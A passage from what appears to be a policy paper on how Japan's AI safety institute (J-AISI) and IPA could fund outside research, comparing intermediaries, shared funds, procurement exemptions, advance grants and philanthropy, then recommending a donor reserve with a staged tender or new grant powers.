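| Intermediary | Too few staff at the institute; many small agreements | IPA's lack of grant powers; payment in arrears | The intermediary, if IPA pays late | CIFAR; the planned Japanese non-profit |
| Shared fund | No reviewers or application system | Grant powers; strong foreign competition | Applicants, if partners stop paying | Alignment Project |
| Exemption from purchasing rules | Some compulsory tenders | Late payment; the choice of what to fund | Applicants, if plans change; taxpayers | ARIA |
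| Small grants paid in advance | Cash flow; some paperwork | Grant powers, unless IPA uses contracts; short jobs | The institute | IPA's provisional payments to developers |
| Private philanthropy | Public law, pay rules and budget deadlines | Little public accountability; dependence on donors | The donor, and recipients if it leaves | Resolution |

For Japan, the quickest route is probably to combine private and public money. Donors could give the planned non-profit a reserve, and J-AISI could hold a tender for a broad study and let the winner subcontract to small groups. IPA would pay as each stage was finished, and the reserve would cover salaries until then. This would probably need no new law, but the non-profit might lose the tender, and J-AISI would still choose the subject.

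Researchers would have more freedom if parliament let IPA make grants. That would take longer, and J-AISI would still need instructions and money to use the new power. J-AISI could start with ten awards, using an outside panel and paying part of each award in advance. If the results were poor, it could stop after losing a small part of its budget.
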